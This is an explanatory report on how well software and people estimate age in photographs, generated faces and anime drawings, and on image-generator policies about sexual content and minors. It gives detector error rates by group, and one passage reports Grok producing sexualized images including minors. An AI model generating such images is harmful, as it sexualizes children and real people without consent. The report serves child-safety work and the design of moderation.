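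Other errors persist across photographs of the same person. The first six algorithms that NIST tested almost always overestimated Kalina's age, typically by about five years. Taking more photographs of him wouldn't have corrected this. Software may underestimate the age of an adult who looks young for her age every time.

Young children's ages are much easier to judge, because their faces are still changing fast. In visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm had an average error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for people aged 30. Judging age becomes difficult again in the teenage years. According to Rijo, the British regulator Ofcom has noted that current tools separate adults from minors reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. That distinction usually doesn't matter for an image generator, since both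 are minors.

### The buffer in age checks

Websites that check visitors' ages allow for these errors by adding a buffer. If the legal limit is 18, a site may let in only people whose age the software estimates at 25 or over, a policy known as Challenge-25. Anyone estimated to be younger has to prove their age in another way, such as with an identity document or a credit card.

The table gives NIST's results for the Regula algorithm with buffers of different sizes. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17 and give more weight to older teenagers, who are more likely to try to get in. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

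| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

With this algorithm, a seven-year buffer, which puts the threshold at 25, stops nearly all the minors. Raising the threshold to 31 stops very few more and doubles the number of adults who have to prove their age. The larger buffer helps more with weaker algorithms. With one from Neurotechnology, 22% of minors passed at a threshold of 25 and 1.6% at 31.

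NIST has since tested newer products. In its May 2026 results, a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest rate of minors passing Challenge-25, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't give the minors' ages, so the figure can't be compared with those in the table.

Averages for all adults understate how often young adults have to prove their age, because few people of 50 look under 25. The Regula algorithm estimated an age of 25 or more for only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds. The other 96% and 88% would have to show a document. On a website, this is a nuisance that takes a minute or two.

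An age buffer has a more serious effect in an image generator than on a website. Most young adults who fail a website's face check still get in by showing a document, but an invented person has no document to show. An operator that required everyone in a sexual image to look at least 25 would refuse nearly all such images of people who look 18 or 20, unless it had other evidence. It might accept that for photorealistic images, where the possible harm is greater.

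### Software built to detect minors

Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, built a network to recognize minors. It estimates a person's age and separately predicts whether the person is under 12, 15, 18 and 21. The public photograph collections they used contain few children under 15, so they trained the network on equal numbers of faces from each of 12 age bands. When training the yes-or-no predictions, they also excluded people very close to each age limit so that the network learned from clearer cases.

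They scored the network with a measure called F2. It combines recall, the share of minors that the software catches, with precision, the share of the people it flags who really are minors:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The measure gives more weight to recall, since missing a minor is usually the worse mistake. On a test of about 39,000 images, with the software set to miss only 1% of minors, the new network raised the F2 score for under-18s from 0.801 to 0.857. From those figures, precision works out to about 56%, up from 45%, so about 44% of the people the new network flagged were still adults. On a harder test, with unusual poses, strong expressions and poor image quality, the F2 score was 0.833, which works out to a precision of about 51%. Precision depends on how many adults and children are in the test, so an operator would see different figures.

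The network did better with younger children, with an F2 score of 0.955 for under-12s and 0.916 for under-15s. This fits NIST's results, where the software performs worst on people close to adulthood.

It is less clear whether a yes-or-no answer about an age limit is better than an estimated age. Hanaoka and colleagues found no advantage for it in NIST's test. But, as Rijo points out, five of the first six developers produced the answer by comparing their own age estimate with the limit, so NIST had hardly tested answers produced any other way. Gaul and colleagues improved their results by adding separate yes-or-no answers and changing how they selected the training images, so the answers may account for only part of the improvement.

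Detecting children in pictures from the internet is harder than detecting them in photographs of well-lit faces. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 automatic methods. Some estimated age from faces, some searched captions for keywords, and others used AI models to interpret the picture or its caption. The best method found 94% of the children, and the researchers concluded that both pictures and captions helped. Captions can help when a face is turned away or too small to read.

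Whether 94% is good enough depends on the number of images. At that rate, a filter would miss about 60 out of a thousand pictures of children, or three million in a training dataset that contained 50 million. The best methods also needed a lot of computing power, which matters more for a dataset of billions of images than for checking one finished picture.

### Multimodal models as age estimators

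Multimodal models, which can take both pictures and text as input, can now estimate a person's age from a photograph without special training. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are more accurate than specialized software on common tests, but that they often recognize the person and recall an age instead of judging the face.

Google's Gemma 3 estimated that the actor Will Smith was 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. It gave the same answer when researchers covered the photograph in heavy noise. For a person it didn't recognize, the noise changed its estimate from 25 to 60.

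To measure the effect, the researchers compared six multimodal models with MiVOLO, a specialized age estimator that was unlikely to have learned about celebrities. They calculated how much more each model's estimates differed from MiVOLO's when the model recognized the person. The extra difference averaged 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.16 for Gemma 3, and less than half a year for three others. The sixth model, Qwen 3.5, differed from MiVOLO by almost eight years whether or not it identified the celebrity correctly. The researchers think it was trying to recall an identity every time.

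An average error of about a year can hide a few very large errors. On photographs of people who weren't famous, two Gemma models' errors formed two separate clusters. The researchers suspect that the models sometimes misidentified the person as someone famous and gave an age that was badly wrong.

If a user uploads a childhood photograph of an actor who is now 35, a multimodal model in an image generator may recognize the actor and treat the child as an adult. A generated face that resembles a celebrity could cause the same mistake. Operators should not test such a model only on celebrity photographs, which make up much of the common test material, because recognition can make the results look more reliable than they are.

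Imgrund and colleagues reduced the problem by altering the model's internal activity so that it behaved as if it didn't recognize the person. The average error fell by 10.8% across the tests, and by up to 25.3%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents another company's closed model can't apply it.

### How well people judge age

Human reviewers also make large errors when they judge age. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale found in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology* (2022) that people were more accurate than the age estimators then available, but that both made similar mistakes, such as overestimating the age of smiling faces. Age estimators have improved since then, so people may no longer be more accurate.

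In a 2009 study by the forensic scientist Cristina Cattaneo and her colleagues, many doctors misjudged the age of adult women in photographs. Medical training doesn't solve the problem because it teaches doctors to recognize stages of physical development, and people finish puberty at different ages. A fully developed woman may be 17 or 27. The study is good evidence that experts can misjudge the age of young-looking adults, but weaker evidence that they mistake minors for adults, because the women in the photographs were adults.

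An operator can reduce some human errors by averaging several reviewers' guesses. Guesses that are too high and too low will partly cancel out, but a mistake that most people share will remain. In the earlier example, observers judged a man of 34 to be 37 on average, so adding more observers would only make the operator more certain that he is 37.

This matters a great deal if the company needs to know a real person's age, but much less if the rule is about apparent age, because the average of many viewers' guesses is a reasonable measure of how old someone looks. A panel of reviewers is therefore better suited to judging how old an invented person looks than whether an unknown girl in a real photograph is 17.

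### Errors by sex and region of birth

Age estimators are generally less accurate for women than for men, and their accuracy also varies by ethnic group. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. For people aged 14 to 30, Hanaoka's April 2025 slides, *FATE*, give average errors ranging from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters more here than how far off it is. The table shows how often five algorithms estimated a 17-year-old's age as 25 or over.

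| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula (2025) | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics (2025) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Czech Technical University (2024) | 46% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Dermalog (2023) | 13% | 14% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
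| Neurotechnology (2023) | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

Most of these algorithms overestimated East African girls' ages more often than the other girls' ages. Regula's had the smallest average error of all 33, but it still judged about one in 14 East African girls aged 17 to be at least 25. A company that chose software by average error alone could therefore miss far more minors in one group than in another.

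The pattern isn't the same for every algorithm. Dermalog's older algorithm made this mistake most often with East European girls, and Neurotechnology's made it most often with East African boys. A general correction for sex or ethnicity would make some products less accurate, so an operator has to test the product it uses. Biometric Update reports that the differences between groups are shrinking in the newest algorithms.

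It isn't clear why girls get more of these large overestimates. Makeup is one possible reason, but NIST didn't measure its effect. Stylized art tends to cause the opposite error, because adult women in it often look younger than they are, so an operator that handles both kinds of image can't use the same correction for both.

People can also treat some girls as older than they are. In *Girlhood Interrupted*, Epstein, Blake and González (2017) surveyed American adults and found that they saw Black girls as more adult than white girls of the same age, for example as needing less protection and knowing more about sex. Respondents did not estimate ages from photographs, so the survey doesn't show how often a reviewer would take a Black girl of 16 for a woman. But the finding is a good reason to check whether human reviewers make the same mistakes as the software, especially if a company trains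 the software on their judgments.

### Requested age and apparent age in generated people

Like a drawn character, an invented person in a photorealistic image has no true age, so researchers cannot calculate an estimator's error in the usual way. They can only compare the estimate with the age in the prompt or the age that viewers perceive, and these may differ because the generator may not have followed the prompt.

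Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared requested and estimated ages for eight image generators in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They requested faces of different ages with words such as "teenager" and "young", and used an age estimator, FairFace, to sort the results into age groups. Most of its mistakes were off by one group. The researchers also looked at the pictures themselves, and often could not distinguish faces requested as teenagers from those requested as young adults. They concluded that the pictures were ambiguous, rather than that the software was poor.

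The finding is plausible but needs a better test. The finding rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images, and they give no figure for how often the two groups looked alike. FairFace placed only 73% of real faces in the right age group across three collections of photographs, so some of the mistakes could be FairFace's. In a stronger study, many people would judge the faces without seeing the prompts. The researchers did this for race, with 19 people and 300 faces, but not for age.

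Some overlap is also expected, because a "teenager" can be 19 and a "young" adult can be 20. But if the generators do produce similar faces for both requests, an operator can't rely on the prompt to determine how old the person will look. A user who asks for a young woman may unintentionally get someone who looks 16.

The same can happen when the prompt doesn't mention age. Wei and colleagues asked each generator for 1,000 portraits of "a person". For six of the eight generators, FairFace put more than 80% of the faces in the 20–39 group. With SANA, a generator from NVIDIA, more than 60% of the faces were white girls or women in the 10–19 group. That group includes adults of 18 and 19, so the share who looked like minors is uncertain, but it was probably large enough to matter for any service built on that model.

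Those default portraits would also make a poor test set for an age estimator. Four of the eight generators produced no Black women or girls under 40 in their 1,000 portraits. NIST's results suggest that many estimators make serious mistakes on this group, so an operator would have to request such faces to test its own software on them.

Emotion words in a prompt can also change the apparent age. Requests for angry, sad, frightened or disgusted people produced more middle-aged faces, while requests for happy people produced younger ones. Adding only the word "happy" to a prompt may therefore make the generated person look younger.

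## How accurately age can be judged in drawn characters

Nobody has tested age estimation on drawn characters at close to the scale of NIST's work with photographs. The most direct evidence comes from a study of anime faces and a study of children's books, both published in 2022. Neither tested whether software can tell drawn adults from drawn minors when the characters are close to 18, the judgment that operators of image generators most need.

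### Predicting an anime character's age from the face

Bisiecka and Borysławski studied whether a forensic expert could work out an anime character's age from facial proportions. They used 173 characters, 86 male and 87 female, who were between 10 and 18 according to the source works. They used only face-on pictures and left out characters who had animal features, such as cat ears, or whose sex was unclear. If a story covered many years, they took the picture from an early episode. These choices made the task easier than judging whatever characters a generator's users request.

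The researchers measured the eyes and the distances from the pupils down to the nose, mouth and chin. To predict age, they used only measurements whose correlation with age was at least 0.4 in either direction, which left five for male characters and three for female ones. They estimated the character's age from each measurement separately and averaged the results.

The table compares their results with those of someone who answers 14 every time without looking at the pictures. This comparison assumes that the characters' ages were spread evenly from 10 to 18.

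| | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, male characters | 44% | 67% |
| Measurements, female characters | 17% | 35% |
| Always answering 14 | 33% | 56% |

Always guessing 14 would be within two years for characters aged 12 to 16, which is five of the nine possible ages, or 56%. Estimates based on the measurements were within two years for 58 of the 86 male characters, about ten more than always guessing 14 would get. They were within two years for 31 of the 87 female characters, compared with about 48 for always guessing 14.

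The result for female characters is poor even if the real ages were not spread evenly. Answering 12 every time would be close enough for everyone aged 10 to 14, and answering 16 would be close enough for everyone aged 14 to 18. Every character in the sample falls within at least one of these ranges, so at least one of the two answers must be close enough for at least half of them, whatever the mix of ages.

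Measuring a face gave worse results than ignoring it, probably because of how the researchers built their equations. They seem to have worked out how each facial proportion changes with age, then solved the equation backwards to get an age from a proportion. When the relation is weak, this method turns small differences between faces into large differences in estimated age. With a correlation of 0.4, the estimates from a single measurement would be spread 2.5 times as widely as the true ages. Averaging several estimates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An equation fitted to predict age directly would have given estimates close to the average age when the proportions were only weakly related to age.

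The result for male characters may also be too favorable. The reported accuracy covers all 173 characters, so the researchers apparently tested the equations on the same characters they had used to derive them, and a method usually does better on those than on new ones. Averaging the estimates also helped little overall. The distance from the pupils to the mouth alone put 31% of the characters within one year of their age, and the full method did no better.

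The article has some smaller errors too. Its discussion gives the two-year result for female characters as 31%, while its table gives 35%. That group had 31 female characters, so someone probably copied the count as a percentage. The printed formula for female characters includes the nose measurement twice and leaves out the chin, presumably by mistake.

Bisiecka and Borysławski concluded that their accuracy was comparable to that of experts judging pictures of real children. They cited a 2011 study in which facial proportions placed about 70% of German and Lithuanian children, and about 80% of Italian children, in the right age group. But that study used four age groups (6, 10, 14 and 18), so a random guess would be right only a quarter of the time. In the anime study, someone who always gave the same answer could be right at least half the time, so a similar percentage was much easier to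 reach by luck.

The study's most important limit for image generators is that its sample included nobody over 18, so it can't show whether facial proportions distinguish adults from minors. A drawn woman of 25 might have the same proportions as many of the girls in the sample, and the equations would then put her age in the teens.

Equations from one set of series may not work on another either. *From Pixels to Personas* (2026), a study of a large collection of anime characters, found that softer or sexualized traits in female characters have become increasingly prominent since the 2000s. Carter and colleagues found that proportions in Western animation also vary with the intended audience. In their measurements, eye roundness was even more closely related to the audience's age than head size was. A generator can imitate all of these styles and mix them in one picture.

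### Software trained on photographs and software trained on drawings

An operator is more likely to use a neural network than facial measurements, and most age estimators learn from photographs. *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books* (Szasz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) compared photo-trained estimators with a classifier trained mainly on illustrations. The study aimed to count which kinds of people appear in American children's books, using 1,130 award-winning titles published between 1923 and 2019.

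The researchers first had to find the faces. In the books that had won two of the oldest awards, Google's standard face detector found 2,957 faces, while one the researchers trained on illustrations found 22,198. Some of those detections were wrong, but in a separate test about 93% of the trained detector's detections were correct. An age estimator that relies on a standard face detector may therefore never examine most of the drawn characters it receives.

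Three research assistants then labeled 980 faces, about 78% of them drawn, as infant, child, teenager, adult, senior or unsure. The researchers used the most common label for each face as the correct answer. They trained one classifier on 700 of these faces and compared it with two others trained only on photographs. The table shows how often each classifier matched the human label on the remaining 280 faces.

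| Training pictures | Child or adult | Five age groups |
|---|---|---|
| 700 faces from children's books | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| About 10,000 photographs from the UTKFace collection | 66.1% | 29.4% |
| About 108,500 photographs from the FairFace collection | 73.4% | 56.5% |

Training on illustrations gave no clear advantage over training on FairFace photographs, possibly because 700 faces are too few when drawing styles vary so much. A large collection of labeled drawings might still help.

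None of the results is impressive compared with always giving the same answer. With five age groups, always answering "adult" would have been right about half the time, since 52% of the 864 faces with a definite label were adults. With two groups, always giving the more common answer would have been right 58% or 68% of the time, depending on whether teenagers counted as children or adults. The 280 test faces may have had a somewhat different mix of ages. Some of them were photographs, so accuracy on drawings alone could be lower than the table suggests.

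The classifier trained on UTKFace photographs labeled far too many of the drawn faces as seniors, so software trained on photographs doesn't always underestimate the ages of drawn characters. An operator can't correct for style by adding a few years to every estimate, because whether the estimates are too high or too low can depend on the product and the drawings.

Age-estimation software can also be less accurate on characters that look much more like photographs than anime does. In *Perceiving Age Beyond Reality*, Xavier, Araujo and colleagues (2026) tested four phone apps on people who were, or were meant to be, either 20 to 30 or 60 to 70 years old. The average error was 4.8 years on ordinary photographs, 6.0 years on photorealistic faces from an image generator, and about nine years on realistic 3D characters made with a tool for game designers.

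They also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, by having it label each picture as a young person or an old person. It was right for 83% of the real people and 96% of the generated ones, but for only 24% of the 3D characters, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of the 3D pictures showed the same five characters with different skin tones, so a few unusual designs could have caused much of the error.

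Some of that error may also come from the designers. The researchers made the 3D characters look younger or older by adjusting their skin and hair, then treated the intended age as correct. When 112 volunteers judged the characters, 40% of the answers for the original young ones were in the 20–29 range and 45% were in the 30–39 range. If a character meant to be 25 looks 33 to most people, an app's estimate of 33 fits her appearance but counts as an eight-year error.

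The uncertainty about stylized images also affects surveys of AI art. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) ran the age estimator MiVOLO on about 40,600 pictures from Civitai, a website where people share image-generation models and the pictures they make with them. The average estimate was 23.7 years for female figures and 31.2 for male ones. The researchers warned that cartoonish features might have distorted these results, but they didn't measure by how much.

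The distortion could be large, because nearly a third of the models on the site were tagged "anime". The gap of more than seven years could mean that users prefer younger women, that the styles make adult women look younger, or that the software misjudges drawings of women. All three may be true. An auditor who uses an estimator built for photographs on images from an anime service will have the same difficulty interpreting the averages.

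*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, using 10,000 captioned pictures of people from the web, each labelled for whether it showed a child. The pictures included cartoons, other drawings and statues. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service found 64% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It detected no face in 15.5% of the pictures with children, so no change to the age threshold could have caught those. The paper mentions fictional depictions as one reason for missed faces but gives no separate score for drawings.

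### The missing test of current models on anime

No published study in English appears to test current multimodal models or a panel of viewers on the ages of anime characters. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no existing model could accurately estimate age in pictures that don't look photographic. They evaluated their own software by asking people to choose the best pictures, which doesn't show how old anyone thought the characters were. Multimodal models have improved much since then, so that statement may be out of date, but without a test, operators have no published error rate to rely on.

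*Classifying Images with Unclear Patterns* (Cunha, 2023), a master's thesis, used CLIP to sort 18,550 anime characters by apparent age. CLIP labeled 87% of them young and the rest old. The thesis doesn't compare these labels with the characters' ages in the source works. "Young" also covers both a woman of 25 and a girl of 10, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of the characters look like minors.

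Multimodal models often recognize a celebrity and give a known age instead of estimating one from the face, and Imgrund and colleagues found that rewording the request made no significant difference. A model might likewise give a famous anime character's age from the source work, however old she looks in the picture. That would help an operator who wanted to know her age in the story, but it would make the model seem better at judging appearance than it is. A fair test on anime would therefore include new characters drawn for it, which could not have been in any model's training data.

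### Two ways to score an estimate

A drawn character has no true age, so researchers can compare an estimator's answers only with the ages given in the source works or with viewers' judgments. The estimator's score may differ greatly depending on which they use.

Bisiecka and Borysławski compared estimates with source ages, which measures how clearly artists show the ages that authors chose. If an author makes a character 25 and an artist draws her with a child's face, an estimate of 13 counts as a mistake even if every viewer would agree with it. Fantasy characters make the problem worse. ACDB's *Character Ages*, part of a fan-made database, lists characters from newborn babies to ancient gods and immortals, with entries for ages such as 349 and 351, which no one could estimate from a drawing.

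Comparing age estimates with viewers' judgments shows how well the estimates match a character's apparent age. Researchers show the same picture to many people separately and record how many take the character for a minor. If 95 out of 100 do, the apparent age is clear enough for most purposes. If 55 do, the character is age-ambiguous, and the disagreement comes from the drawing rather than a fault in the panel.

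Disagreement among viewers also limits how often any software can agree with them. If 60% of viewers think a character is an adult, software that answers "adult" agrees with 60% of them, and no other answer could do better. For characters of ambiguous age, software is more useful when it predicts how viewers will split than when it gives a single age.

Szasz and colleagues measured how far their three labelers agreed by using a statistic called kappa. It is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce:

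kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between labelers, measured by kappa, was 0.66 when they chose between child and adult and 0.52 when they chose among five age groups. Given how common each label was, these values imply that two labelers agreed on roughly four in five faces for the first choice and about two in three for the second. Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes were therefore probably on faces that people also disagreed about.

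Kireev and colleagues report a much higher kappa, about 0.98, for two people who decided whether each picture showed a child. The labelers had to judge apparent age from the picture alone, without looking up who it showed. For both photographs and drawings, they chose "child" if they thought the picture more likely than not showed one.

This result doesn't show that strangers would agree about anime. The two labelers belonged to the research team and discussed their disagreements before the final count. The reported figure matches the 63 of the 10,000 pictures on which they still disagreed afterward. Also, most of the pictures were ordinary web images, which probably included few characters close to 18. An operator who wants to know how ambiguous a drawing is should record each person's answer before any discussion, because discussion reduces disagreement.

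Viewers' familiarity with anime may also affect how they judge a character's age. Öze and Esengöl (2025), in *Perception of anime cartoon characters depending on their visual traits*, showed four anime characters to 156 people who had a background in visual design but didn't know the characters. They concluded that people without experience of anime may misinterpret its visual and facial features, even if they understand design. The study covered general impressions, not age, but people could easily misjudge age in the same way. For example, a newcomer may compare a character's eyes with a real person's, rather than with other characters' eyes as an experienced viewer does.

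A panel should also include people who aren't fans, because a British jury would include many people who never watch anime, and the Korean test uses the view of the average member of society. An operator could recruit both groups and report their answers separately. If fans see an adult and other people see a teenager, a combined average would hide the disagreement.

Panel members should also be able to say that they recognize a character, since they may otherwise give an age they remember from the story. Cunha's thesis included this option in a survey that asked 21 anime viewers to guess from a picture whether a character was a main or supporting one. The majority was right for only 59% of the characters. A neural network trained on the correct answers was right for 65%, but it agreed with the viewers' majority for 67%. Viewers can evidently share a wrong impression of a character's role,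 and software can reproduce it. An estimator of drawn ages could also match viewers' judgments while often being wrong about the age the author intended.

### Uniforms, speech, setting and known characters

When a character's age is unclear from the face, the rest of the picture may help. Courts in South Korea weigh such context, while the British test depends on the impression the image gives. For an operator, context is mostly evidence of the character's age in the story, which can differ from how old she looks. Bisiecka and Borysławski recommend several kinds of contextual evidence but didn't test how reliable any of them are.

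School uniforms are probably the most common clue. The Japanese boys' *gakuran*, a dark jacket with a high collar, and the girls' *sērā-fuku*, a sailor-style uniform, suggest a stage of schooling but not an exact age. Students turn 18 during their last year of high school.

A school uniform is stronger evidence that a character is a minor when few adult characters in the material wear one. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of adults and minors, and 60% of the minors and 5% of the adults wear a school uniform. About 92% of the characters in uniform are then minors. If 40% of the adults wear one, perhaps because the collection has many pictures of costume parties, the share falls to 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real ones. A reviewer should therefore treat a uniform as a reason to look more closely, and give it more weight in a school story than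 in a picture with no story.

Speech habits, such as whether a male character says *boku* or *ore* for "I", are weaker evidence of age in generated images, because a single picture usually has no dialogue and an English translation loses the difference. They are more useful in comics in the original language, where a reviewer can read several pages.

The setting can mislead in a similar way. A classroom contains a teacher as well as pupils, and a family dinner may include people of every age. A setting is better evidence of age when the character has a clear role in it, such as a woman teaching the class or a boy blowing out the candles on a cake marked "9".

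Captions and other text can supply that information, but software doesn't always use it well. Kireev and colleagues gave only the captions of their 10,000 pictures to DeepSeek-V3, a language model, and asked it to identify the pictures that showed a child. It found 46% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Many captions didn't mention the child. The model also missed a caption about high school students standing by a locker, and it flagged one about a pregnant woman's "baby bump". When the researchers combined the captions with Amazon's face analysis, they found 75% of the pictures with children, 11 percentage points more than with face analysis alone, but they also wrongly flagged 8% of the others.

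These captions described existing pictures, and people had mostly written them without trying to influence a safety check, whereas a user writes a prompt to get a particular result. A prompt that places a character in a primary school is good evidence that the user wants a child, but a stated age of 25 is much weaker evidence that the picture will show an adult.

Identifying a known character gives the best evidence of her age in the story. This can work in the user's favor, as when a youthful-looking character is a 30-year-old office worker in the original manga, but a viewer who doesn't know the manga may still see a girl.

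Recognition can go wrong, however. Many characters share a hairstyle and eye color, so a multimodal model might confuse an unknown character with a famous one. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that models make the same mistake with photographs of ordinary people. A character may also be 12 at the start of a series and 20 at the end, so the reviewer has to know which version the picture shows. Fan databases are a convenient place to start, but their entries may be incomplete or wrong. When a decision depends on a character's age, the reviewer should confirm the age in the source work or in a statement by the author, and note which episode or volume it applies to.

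## Writing a rule for characters whose age is unclear

An operator needs a written rule for characters who exist only in a prompt. It also needs one for characters whose age a reviewer has found in the source work, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give that age relative to how old the character looks. Most of the big companies' published policies don't cover either situation.

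### What the published policies cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid users to sexualize anyone under 18 and prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". They don't mention drawings or explain how to decide whether an invented character is under 18. The ban on sexualizing minors almost certainly extends to drawings, because OpenAI already applies it to written fiction. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company describes banning users who tried to make its models write sexual stories about minors.

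OpenAI's policies contain no general ban on sexual content about adults. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* reports that in 2025 the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed only sexual content involving minors as prohibited. But a usage policy only limits what customers may do, so the image generator may still refuse to make content that the policy allows.

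Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans sexually explicit content, such as pornography, and anything related to child sexual abuse or exploitation. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. The policy doesn't mention drawings either, although Google could easily add them. YouTube, which Google owns, expressly covers illustrated and animated content in its *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy*.

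Two other makers of image generators restrict adult material. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban all of it, and their separate ban on sexualizing minors covers "real images as well as generated images". Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans content about sexual acts, and for minors it also bans "suggestive depictions". Stability's policy applies even to people who run its models on their own computers, where the company presumably can't see what they make.

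xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "sexualizing or exploiting children" and sexual alterations of real people's images, with no general ban on adult sexual content. The company's recent history is a reminder that a written rule achieves nothing without enforcement. In early January Grok produced sexualized images of people, including minors, in apparent violation of the policy then in force, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. Two weeks later xAI said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

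Art platforms' rules depend more on style. In May 2023 the Japanese art-sharing site pixiv (2023) clarified its ban on sexual content showing real minors, or photorealistic minors whom viewers could mistake for real people. In April 2024 pixiv (2024) extended its ban on photorealistic sexual images to all photorealistic images. On Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, adult pages may post AI-generated drawings of people, but photorealistic AI images on those pages may show only real people who have documented their consent. As a result, nobody has to guess the age of an invented person who looks real.

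Civitai, the model-sharing site, has long hosted adult content. In December 2023 it added a component to its own generator to prevent sexual images of minors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site later banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. Picrew, a Japanese site where people assemble avatars from parts drawn by artists, forbids using the avatars in adult content.

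The most detailed rules come from platforms where users create characters to chat or play stories with. JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content*, last updated on June 15, 2026, requires both the picture and the text to present an adult. The company removes any image that appears to show someone under 18, whatever age the description gives. A description also breaks the policy if it gives an adult age but says the character attends secondary school. Caveduck, a similar service, rejects sexual characters labeled as adults if their looks, clothing or design resemble a minor's. ISEKAI ZERO's *Content Creator Guide* applies the same principle to interactive stories and illustrates it with pictures its moderators rejected.

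| Company | Date of policy | Adult sexual content | Does the rule on minors cover drawings? | What decides a character's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | No general ban | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Google | December 2024 | Banned, with possible exceptions | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | August 2026 | No general ban, but real people's likenesses are protected | Not mentioned | Not specified |
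| Midjourney | Undated | Banned | Yes, as generated images | Not specified |
| Stability AI | July 2025 | Sexual acts banned | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| pixiv | April 2024 | Drawings allowed, with regional limits | Depends on local law and the company's criteria | Not specified |
| Patreon | Undated | AI drawings allowed | Left to its general guidelines | Left to its general guidelines |
| Civitai (404 Media) | News reports, 2023 and 2025 | Allowed | Not specified | Not specified |
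| Picrew | Undated | Banned | Yes, because no avatar may appear in adult content | Doesn't arise |
| JanitorAI | June 2026 | Allowed | Yes | Picture and text must both indicate an adult |
| ISEKAI ZERO | Undated | Allowed within limits | Yes | A childlike appearance overrides a stated adult age |

A company that bans all sexual content can leave the last column blank without much trouble, because it will refuse the picture anyway. OpenAI's and xAI's published policies have no such ban, so users can't tell from them how either company would treat a drawn woman with a young face. In its *CSAM guidance*, OpenAI advises developers who build on its models to set their own clear rules, but a developer who copied OpenAI's wording would still have to decide what to do about anime.

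### Three ways to design the rule

**Banning all sexual content** is the simplest rule and the right one for most general-purpose generators. Reviewers only have to judge whether a picture is sexual, and a sexual picture is usually refused even if they misjudge the character's age.

A broad ban mainly burdens adults who want lawful pictures of other adults, including artists who work in romance or erotica. It can also block scenes that few people would call sexual. Midjourney's list of things to avoid includes people in showers and on toilets, which would rule out some ordinary slapstick. The ban doesn't completely remove the question of age, either. The operator still has to decide whether a forbidden request only broke its house rules or was an attempt to sexualize a child, because the second may call for banning the user or reporting them to the authorities.

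**A generator can allow adult sexual content but refuse it when a character may be a minor.** JanitorAI, Caveduck and ISEKAI ZERO do roughly this. This rule preserves far more lawful work and aims refusals at the pictures that cause concern.

The weakness of this design is that every sexual request depends on a judgment about age. No published test shows how well current models make that judgment for anime, so the operator has to run its own tests, pay for human review and accept that many drawings of adult women will fail the age check. A small company that can't afford this shouldn't choose this design, however much its users want it.

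**One option is to forbid only what local law forbids.** The main argument for it is that elected legislatures have reached different conclusions about drawings, and a private company arguably has no right to impose the strictest of them on everyone. pixiv comes closest to this design for drawn work. In April 2024 it introduced restrictions for users whose account region was the United States or the United Kingdom, as 404 Media's *Manga Site Blocks Adult Content, But Only for US and UK Users* reported.

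pixiv's experience also shows how hard it is to keep such a system local. According to Đorđe P, in *Pixiv expands list of regions affected by “obscene content” restrictions*, the company extended its restrictions to the European Union in October 2025 and to Australia, Canada and New Zealand that November. It also merged the separate national lists into one, so every clause now applies in every listed region. One clause borrows the language of the Miller test. A user in Berlin is therefore subject to a rule copied from American obscenity law. The system also depends on people giving their real location, which pixiv's *Service Master Terms of Use* require them to do.

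The operator of an image generator also makes the pictures, so the law of the operator's country applies wherever the user lives. Local law is therefore better used to add restrictions to one of the other two designs.

### The rule, step by step

The following rule works with either of the first two designs.

1. Decide whether the request or image is sexual. If it isn't, don't refuse it because a character looks young or because of the art style.
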